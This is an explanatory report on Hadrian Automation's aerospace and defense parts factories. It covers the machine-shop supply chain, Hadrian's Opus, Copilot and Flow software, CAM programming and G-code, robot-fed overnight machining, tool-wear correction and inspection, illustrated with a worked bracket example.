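# Hadrian Automation's AI and robotics factories for aerospace and defense parts

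## What does Hadrian make, and why are these parts hard to buy?

Hadrian Automation is a California manufacturer of precision metal parts for rockets, satellites, aircraft, missiles and submarines. Chris Power, an Australian entrepreneur and the company's chief executive, founded it in 2020. The company grew in Torrance, near Los Angeles, and runs its own factories with newly trained workers, machine tools and robots bought from other companies, and its own software, Opus. It sells parts to order and also offers to design and operate entire factories for customers, a service that Hadrian's *The Future of American Production* calls Factories-as-a-Service. By August 2026 it had nearly 3 million square feet of space at four sites, according to Axios' *Hadrian raises $1.37B amid surging defense-production demand*, and was planning a new headquarters in Los Angeles.

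Most of these precision parts are ordinary components such as brackets, housings, fittings and valve bodies. They are hard to buy partly because each takes a lot of skilled preparation, and partly because the businesses that make them are small, busy and slow to change.

### From drawing to finished part

Not Boring's 2022 essay *Hadrian* follows an order through an ordinary machine shop. (Hadrian sponsored the essay, and the publisher's investment fund holds a small stake in the company.) The customer, say a rocket maker, sends a three-dimensional computer model of the part and a specification that includes the tolerances, which are the amounts by which finished dimensions may differ from the design. If a hole should be 10 millimeters across and the tolerance is 0.02 millimeters either way, several times less than the thickness of a human hair, the finished hole can measure anywhere from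 9.98 to 10.02 millimeters.

Next, the shop prepares a quote. An estimator judges how much metal and how many machine hours the job will take, decides whether the shop's machines can hold the tolerances, and sets a price and a delivery date. Nobody has yet worked out in detail how to cut the part, so the quote depends heavily on the estimator's memory of similar jobs. For an older weapon, the estimator may be starting from a hand-drawn blueprint.

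If the customer accepts, a programmer opens the model in CAM (computer-aided manufacturing) software and plans which tool goes first, how fast it moves and how deep it cuts. The software converts each tool's route, called a toolpath, into G-code, the instructions for the CNC (computer numerical control) machine that cuts the part out of solid metal. For example, the line "G1 X50 F200" moves the cutter in a straight line to the 50-millimeter mark at 200 millimeters a minute. A complicated part can need many thousands of such lines.

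A good G-code program is tailored to one shop's equipment. According to Power, whoever writes it needs to know which cutting tools are on hand and how the particular machine performs (quoted in Rudansky, Harrison and Senthil, *Hadrian*, 2025). So a customer who moves a job to a second shop may have to pay for much of the programming again.

Before cutting a part, a machinist has to clamp the metal in place, a step called fixturing. The clamps must resist the force of the cutter without bending the part, and stay out of the tool's way. Many parts need cuts on several sides, so the machinist turns the part over and clamps it again, and each new clamping can add a small error. Setting up the machine can be the slowest step; machinists at Hadrian told Not Boring that it used to take them an hour or more. The company's engineers thought choosing a fixture was a poor candidate for automation, because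 a trained machinist does it easily, while a couple of PhDs might spend five years writing software to do it and still fail.

Then the machine cuts a first part, and the machinist checks it, adjusts, and cuts another. How smoothly this goes depends on the metal. Aluminum is easy to machine. Not Boring estimates that steel is about 30% harder to automate than aluminum, and that Inconel, a nickel alloy common in rocket engines, is ten times harder.

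Inspectors check each finished part, often with a coordinate measuring machine (CMM), which probes the part at many points and compares the readings with the design. The CMM also needs a program. Aerospace customers expect documents with the delivery, typically a certificate for the metal, the inspection results and a signed statement that the part matches the drawing. Many customers inspect the part again when it arrives.

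All of this matters mainly because machine-shop jobs are generally low-volume work done to order, as the official industry definition, *NAICS 33271*, describes them. Suppose that quoting, programming and setup take ten hours and that each part takes half an hour to cut. An order for ten parts then takes 15 hours, two thirds of them preparation. An order for a thousand takes 510 hours, of which preparation is only 2%. A car company can place orders that large, but a company building its first few satellites has to order in small batches.

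### Who makes the parts now

Prime contractors such as Lockheed Martin and RTX are at the top of the defense supply chain and sell complete weapons or vehicles to the government. They buy large assemblies from first-tier suppliers, which buy smaller assemblies from a second tier, and so on down to the shops that cut single parts. Rocket companies and newer weapons makers buy from many of the same shops. In a 2024 Breaking Defense interview, *How startup Hadrian plans to take over the defense manufacturing world*, Power said that a fighter such as the F-35 can depend on "one guy named Bob", ten layers down the supply chain, who keeps the method for making a component in his head.

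The shops at the bottom are small. Vertical IQ's *Machine Shops*, a trade profile, gives the typical one a single location, about 15 workers and $2.6 million a year in revenue. Mewayz's *Machine Shops*, an undated listing of industry statistics, counts 17,130 firms with 218,350 workers and $44.7 billion in receipts, or about 13 workers and $2.6 million per firm. Both are consistent with the claim by Rudansky and colleagues that roughly 90% of machine shops have fewer than 20 employees. First Research's *Machine Shops Industry Profile* (2025) reports that no major companies dominate the trade, and that shops often operate as de facto subsidiaries of their customers.

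Some other figures fit less well. Not Boring's figure of roughly 3,000 shops can only refer to those that do high-precision work for aerospace and similar buyers. Rudansky and colleagues put annual spending with machine shops at more than $60 billion. That exceeds the combined receipts of all machine shops in the Mewayz count, across all industries, so it probably includes spending with other kinds of manufacturers.

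Not every supplier is tiny. *Written Testimony of Anne D. Shybunko-Moore* (2026) describes GSE Dynamics, a Long Island company with just over 90 employees that makes structural assemblies for the armed forces. Its components go into military helicopters, B-1 and B-52 bombers and the A-10 attack aircraft.

These shops have modernized slowly partly because they are small. Not Boring puts their margins at 15-30% at best and notes that one bad year can close a shop. An owner with 15 workers will struggle to justify hiring a software engineer whose work might take several years to pay for itself, if it ever does. So schedules stay on paper and in email, and methods stay in machinists' heads, where they can be lost when a shop closes. Power told Breaking Defense that almost every day a prime contractor phoned to ask Hadrian to take over the work of a supplier that was going out of business. Power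 has an obvious interest in saying so, but the Pentagon's industrial strategy described a similar strain that year, with inflation, unstable labor and too little capacity hitting small vendors hardest.

### How old are the machinists, and how late are the parts?

The most commonly repeated fact about these shops is their workers' age. *Investing in Hadrian* (Boyle, 2022), written for the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had just invested in the company, put the average lead machinist in the mid-50s. Rudansky and colleagues put the average age of a machine shop operator at 63. Power testified at an April 2025 hearing, published as *Made in the USA* (House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, 2025), that most of the skilled manufacturing workforce was in its late 50s and early 60s, and that training a replacement normally takes 10 to 20 years.

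Official statistics show a younger workforce. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by detailed occupation and age*, the median machinist in 2025 was 45.7 years old, only a little older than the median production worker, at 42.5. The median operator or programmer of CNC tools was 41.2. The figure of 63 cannot describe machinists in general, but it may describe shop owners, whom Not Boring places in their early 60s.

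The same table still shows a retirement problem. Of 309,000 machinists, 97,000 were 55 or older, close to a third, and only 23,000 were under 25. Tool and die makers, who build the specialized tooling that other machinists rely on, were fewer and older, with 13,000 of 29,000 aged 55 or older.

The industry has shrunk since 2014 but has not collapsed. US machine shops employed 216,000 people in 1987, 303,500 at the peak in 2014 and 267,600 in 2024, according to FRED's *Employment for Manufacturing* (2025), a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. The number of machinists across all industries has fallen further. FRED's *Employed full time* (2026) records 469,000 full-time machinists in 2000. The Bureau's 2025 count is well below that, even after adding the 77,000 CNC operators and programmers it lists separately. These figures suggest a long squeeze on skilled labor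 and make it plausible that a shop with a full order book would struggle to add a night shift. They do not support the prediction, repeated by Rudansky and colleagues, that retirements could bring down the industrial base by 2030.

Figures on delivery and quality are harder to check than those on machinists' ages because no official statistics back them. Not Boring, citing Hadrian, reports that 30-40% of parts arrive late or with quality problems, and that orders take 6 to 18 weeks when the shop has promised 3 to 6. Customers also told Hadrian that only a tenth of their suppliers were "good". Rudansky and colleagues report similar figures, with an average part taking 8 to 12 weeks and 40% of orders late or faulty. Hadrian's figures are best read as a competitor's estimates, since it was selling an alternative to these suppliers.

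If the estimate is roughly right, though, the consequences are severe, because an assembly has to wait for its last part. If a unit has ten parts from ten independent suppliers, and each supplier delivers a good part on time 70% of the time, all ten parts arrive good and on time in only about 3% of cases. With suppliers at 95%, that rises to about 60%. Buyers protect themselves by ordering early and holding stock, which ties up money and makes every design change slower and more expensive.

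### Why demand rose

Space companies were the first to feel the shortage keenly. By Not Boring's figures, sending a kilogram to low orbit cost about $177,900 in today's money on a Delta rocket of the 1960s and about $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. Engineers spend years perfecting one satellite when launches are expensive. Cheaper launches let them build, fly, learn and build again, and a four-month wait for a bracket then becomes the slow part of the cycle. There are also many more buyers. Rudansky and colleagues count over 5,000 space companies in the United States as of 2021 and $8.6 billion of funding for space startups in 2024. Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund, an early Hadrian investor who also co-founded a space manufacturer, told Not Boring that demand on the supply chain had been flat for sixty years and then grew "exponentially overnight".

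War added a second source of demand. A missile can be used only once, so replacing each one fired takes a full set of new parts. Breaking Defense reported that by 2024 the fighting in Ukraine and Gaza had put weapons makers under pressure to raise output. Two years later Axios wrote that US forces were firing interceptors and missiles faster than US factories could replace them, although the Pentagon denied that its stocks were depleted. ProPublica's *A Startup Tied to Donald Trump Jr*, from November 2026, describes a severe shortage of some munitions because of the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

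Submarine production has the same problem, though it is unfolding more slowly. The Navy is building Virginia-class attack submarines and Columbia-class ballistic missile submarines at the same time, and both programs are behind schedule. Power told the House subcommittee that money was no longer the main constraint in shipbuilding and munitions, and that people running the programs said they could not find enough welders, machinists or quality inspectors at any budget. In March 2026 the Navy said that Hadrian would mass-produce components for both classes in Alabama.

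### Why Power built new factories

Before founding Hadrian, Power ran an online retailer and then worked in Australia at Ento, which made software for scheduling shift workers at blue-collar businesses. Power found the job frustrating. By his account in Not Boring, better scheduling could have made clients 50-60% more efficient, but they gained only 8-15% because managers bought the software and kept their old habits and systems. Ento was selling contracts worth $500,000 a year to companies that could have saved $20 million.

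Power decided to own the businesses as well as the software. In September 2018, Power moved to the United States, rented a cheap room in Texas and cold-called hundreds of plant managers to find an industry to enter. Aerospace and defense stood out because the suppliers were fragmented, their owners were aging and their customers were impatient. A year later, Power set up ADSC, a small private equity fund, to buy machine shops and improve them with technology. The fund raised money and sent letters of intent to several shops.

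Power then dropped the plan for two reasons. First, a shop that has grown over decades might own 40 machines, no two alike and each with its own code, and Power argued that software for such a shop becomes impossibly complicated. Standardizing the machines before writing the software is easier, which in practice means starting with an empty building. Second, buying shops would change who owned them without training any new machinists. Even so, Power thought the fund would probably have made money. In December 2020, a month after Hadrian's founding, the fund returned its unspent capital to its investors, many of whom put money into the new company.

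An earlier company, Plethora, launched in 2013, raised $35 million to build automated machine shops, and failed. Former employees and investors told Not Boring that it had accepted too wide a range of work and spent years writing software for tasks a person could do easily. Founders Fund and Lux Capital lost money on Plethora but still invested in Hadrian. Hadrian started more narrowly, with high-precision aluminum parts in a limited set of shapes for space companies that cared more about speed than price. Software would take over the repetitive work, while people would still choose the fixtures.

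## How does Hadrian's software turn a drawing into a price and a cutting program?

Hadrian's software does much of the preparation that an ordinary shop does by hand. It reads the customer's files, works out a price, plans the cutting and schedules the job. People check the results and still write programs for difficult parts. The company has published little technical detail, so most of what outsiders know comes from its job advertisements, interviews with Power and profiles written for investors.

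Suppose a satellite maker orders 40 aluminum brackets. Each has a bore (a smooth, accurate hole, here for a bearing) 20 millimeters across, with a tolerance of 10 microns either way. A micron is a thousandth of a millimeter, so the finished bore must measure between 19.99 and 20.01 millimeters. All times and quantities in this example are invented.

### Opus, Copilot and Flow

On its website, Hadrian calls the software Opus and describes it as an AI-powered platform that interprets old designs and automates manufacturing and inspection. In its job advertisements, the company also uses the names Copilot, for software that works out how to make and measure a part, and Flow, for software that manages orders and the factory floor.

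Hadrian's *Backend Software Engineer (CMM Team)*, an older job advertisement, lists three functions for Copilot: programming the cutting machines, programming the CMMs that measure finished parts, and design-for-manufacturing analysis, which means checking whether and how the factory can make a design. Hadrian still used the name in July 2026, when its *Machine Learning Engineer* (2026), an advertisement for a language-model specialist, described Copilot as a system for automating that analysis and "generating manufacturing processes".

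In 2022, Not Boring described Flow as the factory operating system that everyone at Hadrian used. By July 2026, it coordinated work across many factories, according to Hadrian's *Senior Engineering Manager, Factory Core* (2026). One part of it runs the shop floor, inventory and warehouse.

Opus is probably an umbrella name for Copilot and Flow, since its description covers the work of both, but Hadrian has not said so explicitly. Its website describes Opus without naming the other two, and the July 2026 advertisements describe Copilot and Flow without naming Opus. In January 2026 the company extended the Opus platform beyond cutting metal to 3D printing, as Digital Engineering 24/7 reported in *Hadrian Starts Up Additive Manufacturing Division* (2026).

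### Reading the customer's files

A customer may send a 3D computer-aided design (CAD) model, a PDF drawing, or a sketch with instructions. The software has to turn any of these into a list of dimensions, tolerances, materials and quality requirements. A CAD model alone often doesn't include all of this information. The bracket's model might show a 20-millimeter-wide hole, while the 10-micron tolerance appears only in a note on the PDF.

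Hadrian uses several kinds of AI model for this. Some find the notes, tables and views on a page. A second *Machine Learning Engineer* advertisement (2026), for a vision specialist, describes models that detect objects and trace their outlines. Other models turn images of notes into text. Fine-tuned language models then sort the documents, extract the important values, and combine information spread over many pages.

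Old blueprints are harder because a flat drawing shows a part from only a few sides, and a person or software has to work out the solid shape that fits all of them. The draftsman may also have left out a dimension that the original machinist knew by heart. In 2024 Breaking Defense reported that Hadrian had AI software for turning hand-drawn blueprints into digital ones. It is not clear how often a person at Hadrian still has to redraw the part.

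A small reading error can be expensive. If the software misreads the bracket's tolerance of 0.010 millimeters as 0.10, the allowance becomes ten times looser. The factory might then quote a low price, choose a cheap way to make the hole, and produce 40 brackets that fail inspection.

Errors also add up over a drawing. Suppose the bracket's drawing has 30 notes and the software reads each one correctly 99% of the time, with errors falling at random. The software would misread at least one note on about a quarter of such drawings. At 99.9% accuracy, it would do so on only about 3%. This helps explain why Hadrian told applicants that every percentage point of accuracy saves years of labor. The company has not published its error rates.

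### Deciding whether to take the job, and at what price

The next stage produces a price, a delivery date and a recommendation on whether to accept the order. Rudansky and colleagues summarize it as deciding whether Hadrian can make the part, whether it should, and what the part will cost. In February 2024, four manufacturing engineers were using the software to review customers' drawings and models.

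The first question is largely geometric. Hadrian's *Computational Geometry Software Engineer* describes programs that analyze CAD models to determine whether the company can make a part and to generate a process for making it. Such programs can look for features known to cause trouble. For instance, a round cutter cannot leave a sharp inside corner, and a deep, narrow pocket needs a long, thin tool that bends under load. The bracket would pass easily, though its bore needs extra care.

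The main unknown in the price is time. Suppose the bracket needs four hours of programming and fixture design, one hour of setup, and 12 minutes of cutting per piece. Forty pieces take eight hours to cut, so the whole job takes 13 hours, not counting inspection. If each bracket takes 18 minutes instead, the job grows by four hours, or nearly a third, and Hadrian has to absorb the cost or deliver late. A repeat order is less risky to price because Hadrian already has the program and knows how long the cutting takes.

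Human reviewers can catch some bad estimates, but Hadrian has not disclosed how many quotes go out without human review. Deciding whether Hadrian should make a part also takes commercial judgment, because a part that can be made may still be a poor use of a busy machine.

Other companies sell software that automates quoting. According to MTDCNC, a machining trade outlet, software from the US firm Paperless Parts checks technical feasibility while a shop prepares its quote, instead of after it has won the work. The outlet reports in *Advanced digital manufacturing with AI-powered solutions* that the product cuts a week-long quoting process to 24 to 48 hours. Hadrian may have an advantage because it can compare each estimate with what happened on its own machines.

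### Choosing the tools and cuts

Once the customer accepts, Copilot helps to plan the clamping and the cuts, and CAM software draws the toolpaths.

For the bracket, a programmer might plan two clampings. In the first, the machine mills the mounting face and most of the outline, then drills the hole to 19 millimeters. An ordinary drill tends to wander and leaves a hole much too rough for a 10-micron tolerance, so a second tool widens the hole to 19.8 millimeters and a single-tipped boring tool removes the last tenth of a millimeter from each side. This light cut puts little force on the boring tool, so the tool bends less. Cutting the hole and the mounting face in the same clamping keeps them in line with each other. The machinist then turns the bracket over for the second clamping, and the machine finishes the back.

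Some of this software comes from other companies. In *CAM Programmer*, a job advertisement from after it announced its Arizona factory, Hadrian seeks people to work in the commercial packages hyperMILL and Siemens NX, with Copilot connected to them. Hadrian expects the programmers to use Copilot every day. They also design the fixtures, a task Hadrian already left to people in 2022.

Hadrian does standardize this work. One rule in the advertisement is 3-2-1 locating, in which the part rests against three points on one face, two on a second and one on a third, so it can sit in only one position. Another is error-proofing, such as adding a pin that stops a worker from loading the bracket backward. Fixture designers also use equations to link dimensions, so a fixture can change size with the part. The programmer writes setup instructions that someone with little experience can follow.

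A plan that looks right on screen can still produce a bad part. If the clamps squeeze the bracket too hard, the machine can cut a round bore that springs into an oval when the machinist releases the clamps. With only 10 microns to spare, a small distortion is enough to ruin the part. An experienced programmer would see the risk and clamp the bracket where it is stiffest. Hadrian has not disclosed how much of a typical plan Copilot proposes, or how much of that its programmers change.

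### Writing the G-code

Turning toolpaths into G-code is the most mechanical step. A program called a post-processor translates each path into the dialect of a particular machine. In one common dialect, the bracket's final boring cut could be:

"G85 X30 Y25 Z-15 R2 F120"

This line moves the tool to a point 30 millimeters along and 25 millimeters across, feeds it from 2 millimeters above the surface to 15 millimeters below it at 120 millimeters a minute, and draws it back out. The bore's diameter, 20 millimeters, depends on how far the cutting tip sits from the tool's center, not on anything in the line. So a correct program can still cut a hole of the wrong size if someone has set the tool badly or the tip has worn down.

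Programmers normally simulate a program before using it. Simulation can show a tool hitting a clamp or leaving metal uncut, but a basic simulation assumes that tools stay sharp and nothing bends. The faults it misses appear during machining or at inspection. Hadrian has advertised for staff to correct existing part programs. These staff study CMM measurements, reread the customer's specification and inspect the fixtures to find a lasting fix. Some faulty programs evidently reach Hadrian's factory floor, as they do in any machine shop.

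Programming takes a couple of hours at Hadrian, according to Rudansky and colleagues. The finished package for the bracket would include one program for each clamping, a tool list, fixture designs and setup instructions.

### Scheduling the job

Flow uses the package, the due date and the state of the factory to place the job in the queue. It also turns the plan into checklists for workers. In 2022 Not Boring reported that Flow simulated the factory in the background and revised the schedule as people completed their steps. If a job needed a particular tool in the morning, Flow could prompt someone to prepare it the night before. When the machinist was ready, they could select the right file for the right machine with one click. Hadrian's *Manufacturing the Future*, a later advertisement, says that Flow also automates supply chain operations. Customers can also use Flow to see what stage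 their order has reached.

The schedule depends on accurate time estimates. At 12 minutes each, the 40 brackets fit into an eight-hour night, but at 18 minutes each, only 26 would be ready by morning and the next job would start late. Late metal deliveries and broken tools can cause similar delays.

People still watch for bottlenecks and gaps in capacity. Serendipath's *Master Scheduler, Special Projects*, a listing for a job at Hadrian, includes identifying these problems and recommending corrections among the duties. The listing covers special projects, so routine orders may need less attention.

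### Where Hadrian uses AI

The clearest evidence of AI in Hadrian's software is in reading documents. The July 2026 job advertisements describe language models and vision models, along with two ways to train them when examples are scarce. In active learning, engineers choose the drawings that would improve a model the most, often those on which its predictions are least certain, and have people label them. Synthetic data consists of artificial examples with known answers, such as a clean drawing that an engineer has rotated, smudged or filled with new dimensions. Hadrian's *Machine Learning Engineer*, an advertisement from after the August 2026 funding round, also mentions vision-language models, which handle images and text together.

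Much less is known about how the software chooses tools and cuts. The geometry advertisement lists C++, Python and fast computation on graphics chips, which would suit conventional algorithms as well as machine learning. Copilot might choose a boring tool by following a rule that an expert wrote, searching through many possible plans, or using a model trained on past jobs, and it could well combine these methods. Hadrian has not disclosed which methods Copilot uses, which AI models the company started from, how large its training set is, or what share of cutting programs need no human correction.

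These job advertisements show what Hadrian is trying to build and which skills it needs, but they are weak evidence of how well the finished system works.

### Does owning a factory provide better data?

Power's main reason for building factories instead of selling software is data. A good program depends on the tools and machines of the shop that runs it, and Power told Rudansky and colleagues that a standalone software company never knows enough about them to "close a loop" between its instructions and their results. A factory owner can record the drawing, the program, the state of the tools and the final measurements, and use the measurements to improve the next program.

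If the tip of the boring tool wears down by 5 microns, the radius of the bracket's hole shrinks by that amount and its diameter by 10 microns, which uses up the entire allowance in that direction. A software vendor with only the CAD model and the program cannot tell why the bracket failed. Hadrian scans its tools with lasers to track their wear, so it can trace the undersized hole to the worn tip.

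Power adds that there is little public data to learn from. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) restrict who may see US defense designs, and showing one to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States. Hadrian's own engineers must therefore be US citizens, permanent residents or others who qualify under the rules, and a missile supplier cannot post its drawings and cutting programs publicly online. *Hadrian CEO Chris Power on autonomous factories, the US manufacturing deficit* (2025), TBPN Digest's summary of a March interview, reports that Power sees the lack of public data as the reason off-the-shelf AI models and CAM tools do not work for Hadrian. Power also said that no other company was producing a labeled manufacturing dataset in real time, inside a factory, every day.

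The argument about feedback is stronger than the one about ITAR. Export rules keep defense drawings private, but a vendor could learn a lot from parts the rules do not cover, because aluminum cuts the same way in a civilian bracket as in a missile. Customers also rarely want their designs published, and many machinists never write down why they chose a tool. A vendor could overcome some of these obstacles by persuading its customers to share their measurements. It might then learn from many kinds of machine, whereas Hadrian learns mostly from its own.

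Hadrian's dataset may not be very large. Rudansky and colleagues report that the Torrance factory makes about 10,000 unique parts a month. If each has a different design, a year's work would yield 120,000 examples, which is useful but small by the standards of modern AI. Many repeat orders would lower that number. The company's use of synthetic data suggests that real examples are still scarce.

Hadrian's programmers work in hyperMILL and NX, which are commercial CAM packages, so Power's dismissal of off-the-shelf tools also needs qualifying. The company has automated such packages at least as much as it has replaced them. General-purpose AI models have also improved a great deal since March 2025, so their failure on Hadrian's work then is weak evidence of how they would do now.

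### What a software vendor can do

CloudNC, a British company that sells programming software to other manufacturers, has taken the approach that Power rejected. It has been working on the problem since 2015, according to Xometry Pro's *Automating G Code for CNC Machines* (2025), an interview with CloudNC's chief operating officer, Jason Bowes. Its product, CAM Assist, analyzes a part and runs through hundreds or thousands of ways to make it with various tools, Fortune (2025) reported. It discards the inefficient ones, improves the best and produces instructions for the machine, which an operator can transfer on a USB stick.

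For the bracket, CAM Assist could compare different orders of cuts and different tools for the hole, much as a programmer would. But no data comes back on the USB stick, so CloudNC will not find out whether the bore was 20.00 or 19.98 millimeters wide unless the customer reports the measurements. Theo Saville, CloudNC's chief executive, told Fortune that data for perfecting such models is extremely difficult to obtain. His comment supports Power's diagnosis, although CloudNC has still built and sold a product.

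Larger software companies are in the market too. Hexagon, a Swedish industrial technology group, sells a programming assistant called ProPlanAI. MTDCNC reports both that the assistant cuts programming time by 70-75% and that it turns days of work into minutes. The claims are inconsistent, since a 75% saving would cut an eight-hour day to two hours.

Time saved is also an incomplete measure of success, because a program generated in ten minutes could still need three hours of expert repair or produce a first part that has to be scrapped. A fairer test would give Copilot, CAM Assist and ProPlanAI the same unfamiliar parts, machines and tools, then measure the hours of human correction and the share of first parts within tolerance. Hadrian has not published such results, so there is no good way to tell whether owning the factory has made its programming software better than its rivals'.

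## How do the machines cut and measure parts with few people present?

Hadrian's machines can cut metal for hours without an operator because people set up the work beforehand. Technicians cut the metal to size with saws, measure the tools and load a store beside the machines, and robot arms feed the machines from that store overnight. In remarks quoted by Rudansky and colleagues, Power described everyone leaving at 5 or 5:30 while the machines kept running, and said the only manual job was to "put the block of metal on and press go". Hadrian's job advertisements show much more manual work than that, especially in inspection.

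### Matching machines

Hadrian buys its machine tools from Hermle, a German company known for five-axis milling machines. These machines move the tool and also tilt and turn the part, so the cutter can reach five sides of a block in one clamping, all except the side against the clamps.

A floor of identical machines makes the software much simpler. Suppose a factory needs to run any of 100 jobs on any of ten machines. If all ten are different, programmers may have to adapt and test 1,000 combinations of job and machine. If the machines match, and each has the same tools in the same numbered slots, they need only 100 programs. Scheduling gets easier too, because any free machine can take over the work of one that breaks down. In *LA Tech Week 2022* (Power and Hsu, 2022), Power compared the factory to a data center, where a customer buys computing time without caring which server does the work.

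Other shops standardize for the same reason. Machinery Market describes a subcontractor that chose Hermle machines partly because they came with the same make of control as its existing machines, so old programs needed hardly any editing.

Even two machines of the same model can differ by a few microns, which matters for the bracket's bore, so someone has to calibrate each one. Hadrian has also come to use a wider range of machines as it has taken on more kinds of part. Hadrian's *CNC Machining Technicians & Operators* (2026) advertised jobs on five-axis mills, large gantry machines, combined milling and turning machines, and machines that cut with electric sparks. In Arizona, Hadrian has looked for programmers with experience of both Heidenhain and Fanuc controls, which use different programming dialects. The software savings probably apply more within each group of similar machines than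 across a whole factory.

### Pallets, robot arms and the "parking lot"

Shops usually standardize clamping with pallets, metal plates that lock into the same position in every machine. People can clamp the next job onto one pallet while the machine cuts the parts on another. In 2022 machinists at Hadrian told Not Boring that they could have a pallet ready within 20 minutes, down from an hour or more, because someone had already prepared the tools.

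Pallets also simplify loading, because a robot can grip every pallet in the same way whatever is clamped on top. Modern Machine Shop credits this approach with letting the company KAD Models automate small batches of varied parts. For a run of similar parts, the robot can instead load bare blanks into clamps that stay in the machine. An article on Hermle's equipment, *Perfection in automation*, describes a double gripper that holds a blank and a finished part at once, so the robot can swap them in one trip to the machine.

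Hadrian uses robot arms to move metal and, during some cuts, to hold it. When nobody is there to unload parts, the arms put them in a store that Chris Baker, Hadrian's vice president of operations, calls "the big parking lot". It holds raw metal waiting for a machine, as well as parts finished overnight until someone can take them to inspection. Hermle sells a smaller store of this kind. According to Machinery Market, one at Stoneswood Precision holds 12 pallets on two levels and has a handling unit that turns, lifts and slides them into place.

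None of this hardware is new or exclusive to Hadrian, so a rival with enough money could buy much the same equipment. *Five-axis machining centre gains robot for handling and second-op machining* (2006) reported that Hermle was exhibiting a robot-loaded cell. *Youthful experimentation was yesterday*, a Hermle customer story, describes a robot-fed machine at PAWA-Tech that mills overnight and spends twice as much time cutting as it did before the robot arrived.

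Hadrian designs some of the equipment around the machines and writes the software that connects it. Hadrian's job posting *Mechanical Engineer, Factory Automation* covers grippers, fixtures and the layout of cells, which are groups of machines and robots that work together. Hadrian's *Backend Tech Lead Factory Automation* is a posting for someone to lead work on robot and cell-control code. The cell that Lockheed Martin (2025) agreed to host at a missile plant combines CNC machines, robots, inspection and Hadrian's software.

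Moving parts between cells seems less automated. In August 2026, Hadrian advertised for its first automation engineer for material flow, who would turn its cells into a factory "instead of a collection of islands" (*Automation Engineer, Material Conveyance*, 2026). The work includes mobile robots, conveyors and cranes, and recovery from jams and failed transfers. People probably still carry a lot of the metal between cells.

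### A night with the brackets

Technicians' hours give a rough idea of how long the machines run alone. Hadrian's *Factory Technician*, posted in October 2025, advertised a first shift in Torrance from 7:30 am to 4 pm. Hadrian's *Factory Technician* (2026), posted in August 2026 for Mesa, Arizona, advertised a second shift from 3:30 pm to midnight. A factory running both shifts would have no technicians from midnight to 7:30 am on a weekday, unless it also ran a third. That gap is shorter than the one Power described, but it is long enough for 37 of the satellite maker's 40 brackets at 12 minutes each.

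Preparation for the night might start in the afternoon, when a technician saws aluminum bar into 40 blanks and measures them. Another assembles the drill, the milling cutters and the boring tool, and measures each one on a presetter, a bench instrument that records a tool's length and radius. A machinist fixes two sets of clamps to a pallet, one for each side of the bracket, and runs the first piece while watching it. An inspector measures that piece. If it passes, the remaining 39 blanks go into the store, and the technicians go home at midnight.

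Now the cell's controller takes over. It checks that the machine is idle and its door is open. The arm then sets a blank against the locating points. The clamps close, a sensor confirms the pressure, the door shuts and the program starts. The machine mills the mounting face and bores the hole. The arm turns the bracket over and places it in the second set of clamps, where the machine finishes the back. The arm then puts the bracket in the store and picks up another blank. By 7:30, if all has gone well, the store contains 37 new brackets and two blanks.

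### What goes wrong at night

Quite a few things can interrupt the run:

- **A broken tool.** If the drill snaps, the boring tool that follows it will hit solid metal. A check after drilling can detect that the drill is too short. The machine can then use a spare, if someone has loaded one, or stop.
- **Chips.** Long curls of aluminum can wrap around a tool or jam the clamps. A small chip can do damage without stopping anything. If a chip 50 microns thick lies under one end of the bracket while the machine cuts the back, that end comes out 50 microns too thin. Coolant or a blast of air can clear most chips away, and some clamps can sense a gap under the part.
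- **A misloaded blank.** The arm may set a blank down crooked, or a technician may have put a blank for another job in the store. A touch probe in the machine can find the metal's edges before the first cut.
- **A bad program.** A mistake in the G-code can drive the tool into a clamp, or cut the same wrong dimension on every piece. This is why a machinist watches the first bracket. The risk returns when the machine moves on to the next job in the queue.

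Even rare faults matter over a night. If each 12-minute cycle had a 1% chance of stopping the machine, about three in ten machines would be idle by morning.

A machine that halts at 1 am loses six and a half hours. If it keeps cutting with a chipped tool instead, it also wastes about 30 blanks, and someone has to sort the good brackets from the bad. But checks that are too sensitive will stop the machine when nothing is wrong, so engineers have to choose how much deviation to allow.

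### Correcting for worn tools

Cutting tools also wear gradually. Power told Rudansky and colleagues that each type of part needs 40 to 200 cutting tools and a tool might last a thousand minutes. In an ordinary shop, a good machinist looks at a tool, judges that it has lost perhaps 5 microns, and enters a correction at the machine. That is hard to keep up across a hundred tools and many jobs, so Hadrian scans the tools and measures them again with a laser at each tool change.

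In a typical system of this kind, a laser beam crosses part of the machine's working space. The machine moves the spinning tool toward the beam until the tip blocks it. The control records the tool's position at that moment and calculates the tool's length, or its radius if the tool came in from the side. The difference between this result and the original measurement is the wear.

For many cuts, the correction equals the wear. If a milling cutter has become 5 microns shorter, the control lowers it by 5 microns. If its radius has shrunk by 5 microns, the control moves its path 5 microns closer to the wall.

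The bracket's bore is more awkward. Its size depends on how far the tip sits from the tool's center, so 5 microns of wear brings the bore down to 19.990 millimeters, the smallest size the customer will accept. Shifting the tool's path won't help, because that only puts the hole in the wrong place. Someone has to adjust the tip, or the machine has to change to a spare boring tool. (Some boring tools can adjust themselves, and a programmer could also choose to finish the hole with a smaller cutter that travels in a circle.)

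If the tip loses a micron of radius every eight brackets, it will use up the whole allowance by the fortieth. A cautious programmer might have the machine change tools after 3 microns of wear, or 24 brackets, when the bore measures 19.994 millimeters. The laser lets the machine do this at night if the spare tool is already loaded.

Laser measurement is not special to Hadrian either. Burgess Fab, another machine shop, lists Blum laser equipment among the features of its mills.

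### Measuring the brackets

The laser measures only the tool. If the clamps have squeezed the bracket out of shape, the hole can be wrong even when the tool is perfect, so a coordinate measuring machine (CMM) measures the bracket itself.

The CMM touches the wall of the bore with a small ball on the end of a probe, perhaps at eight points at each of three depths, and its software fits a shape to the points. The CMM needs this many points because a hole can be oval. A bore that measures 20.008 millimeters across in one direction and 19.986 in the other averages 19.997, which is within tolerance, but the bore is too small in the narrow direction.

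Temperature also affects the measurement. Aluminum expands by about 23 millionths of its length per degree Celsius, so a bracket 5 degrees too warm has a bore about 2.3 microns too wide, which is nearly a quarter of the allowance on one side. An inspector therefore lets the part cool first or corrects for the heat.

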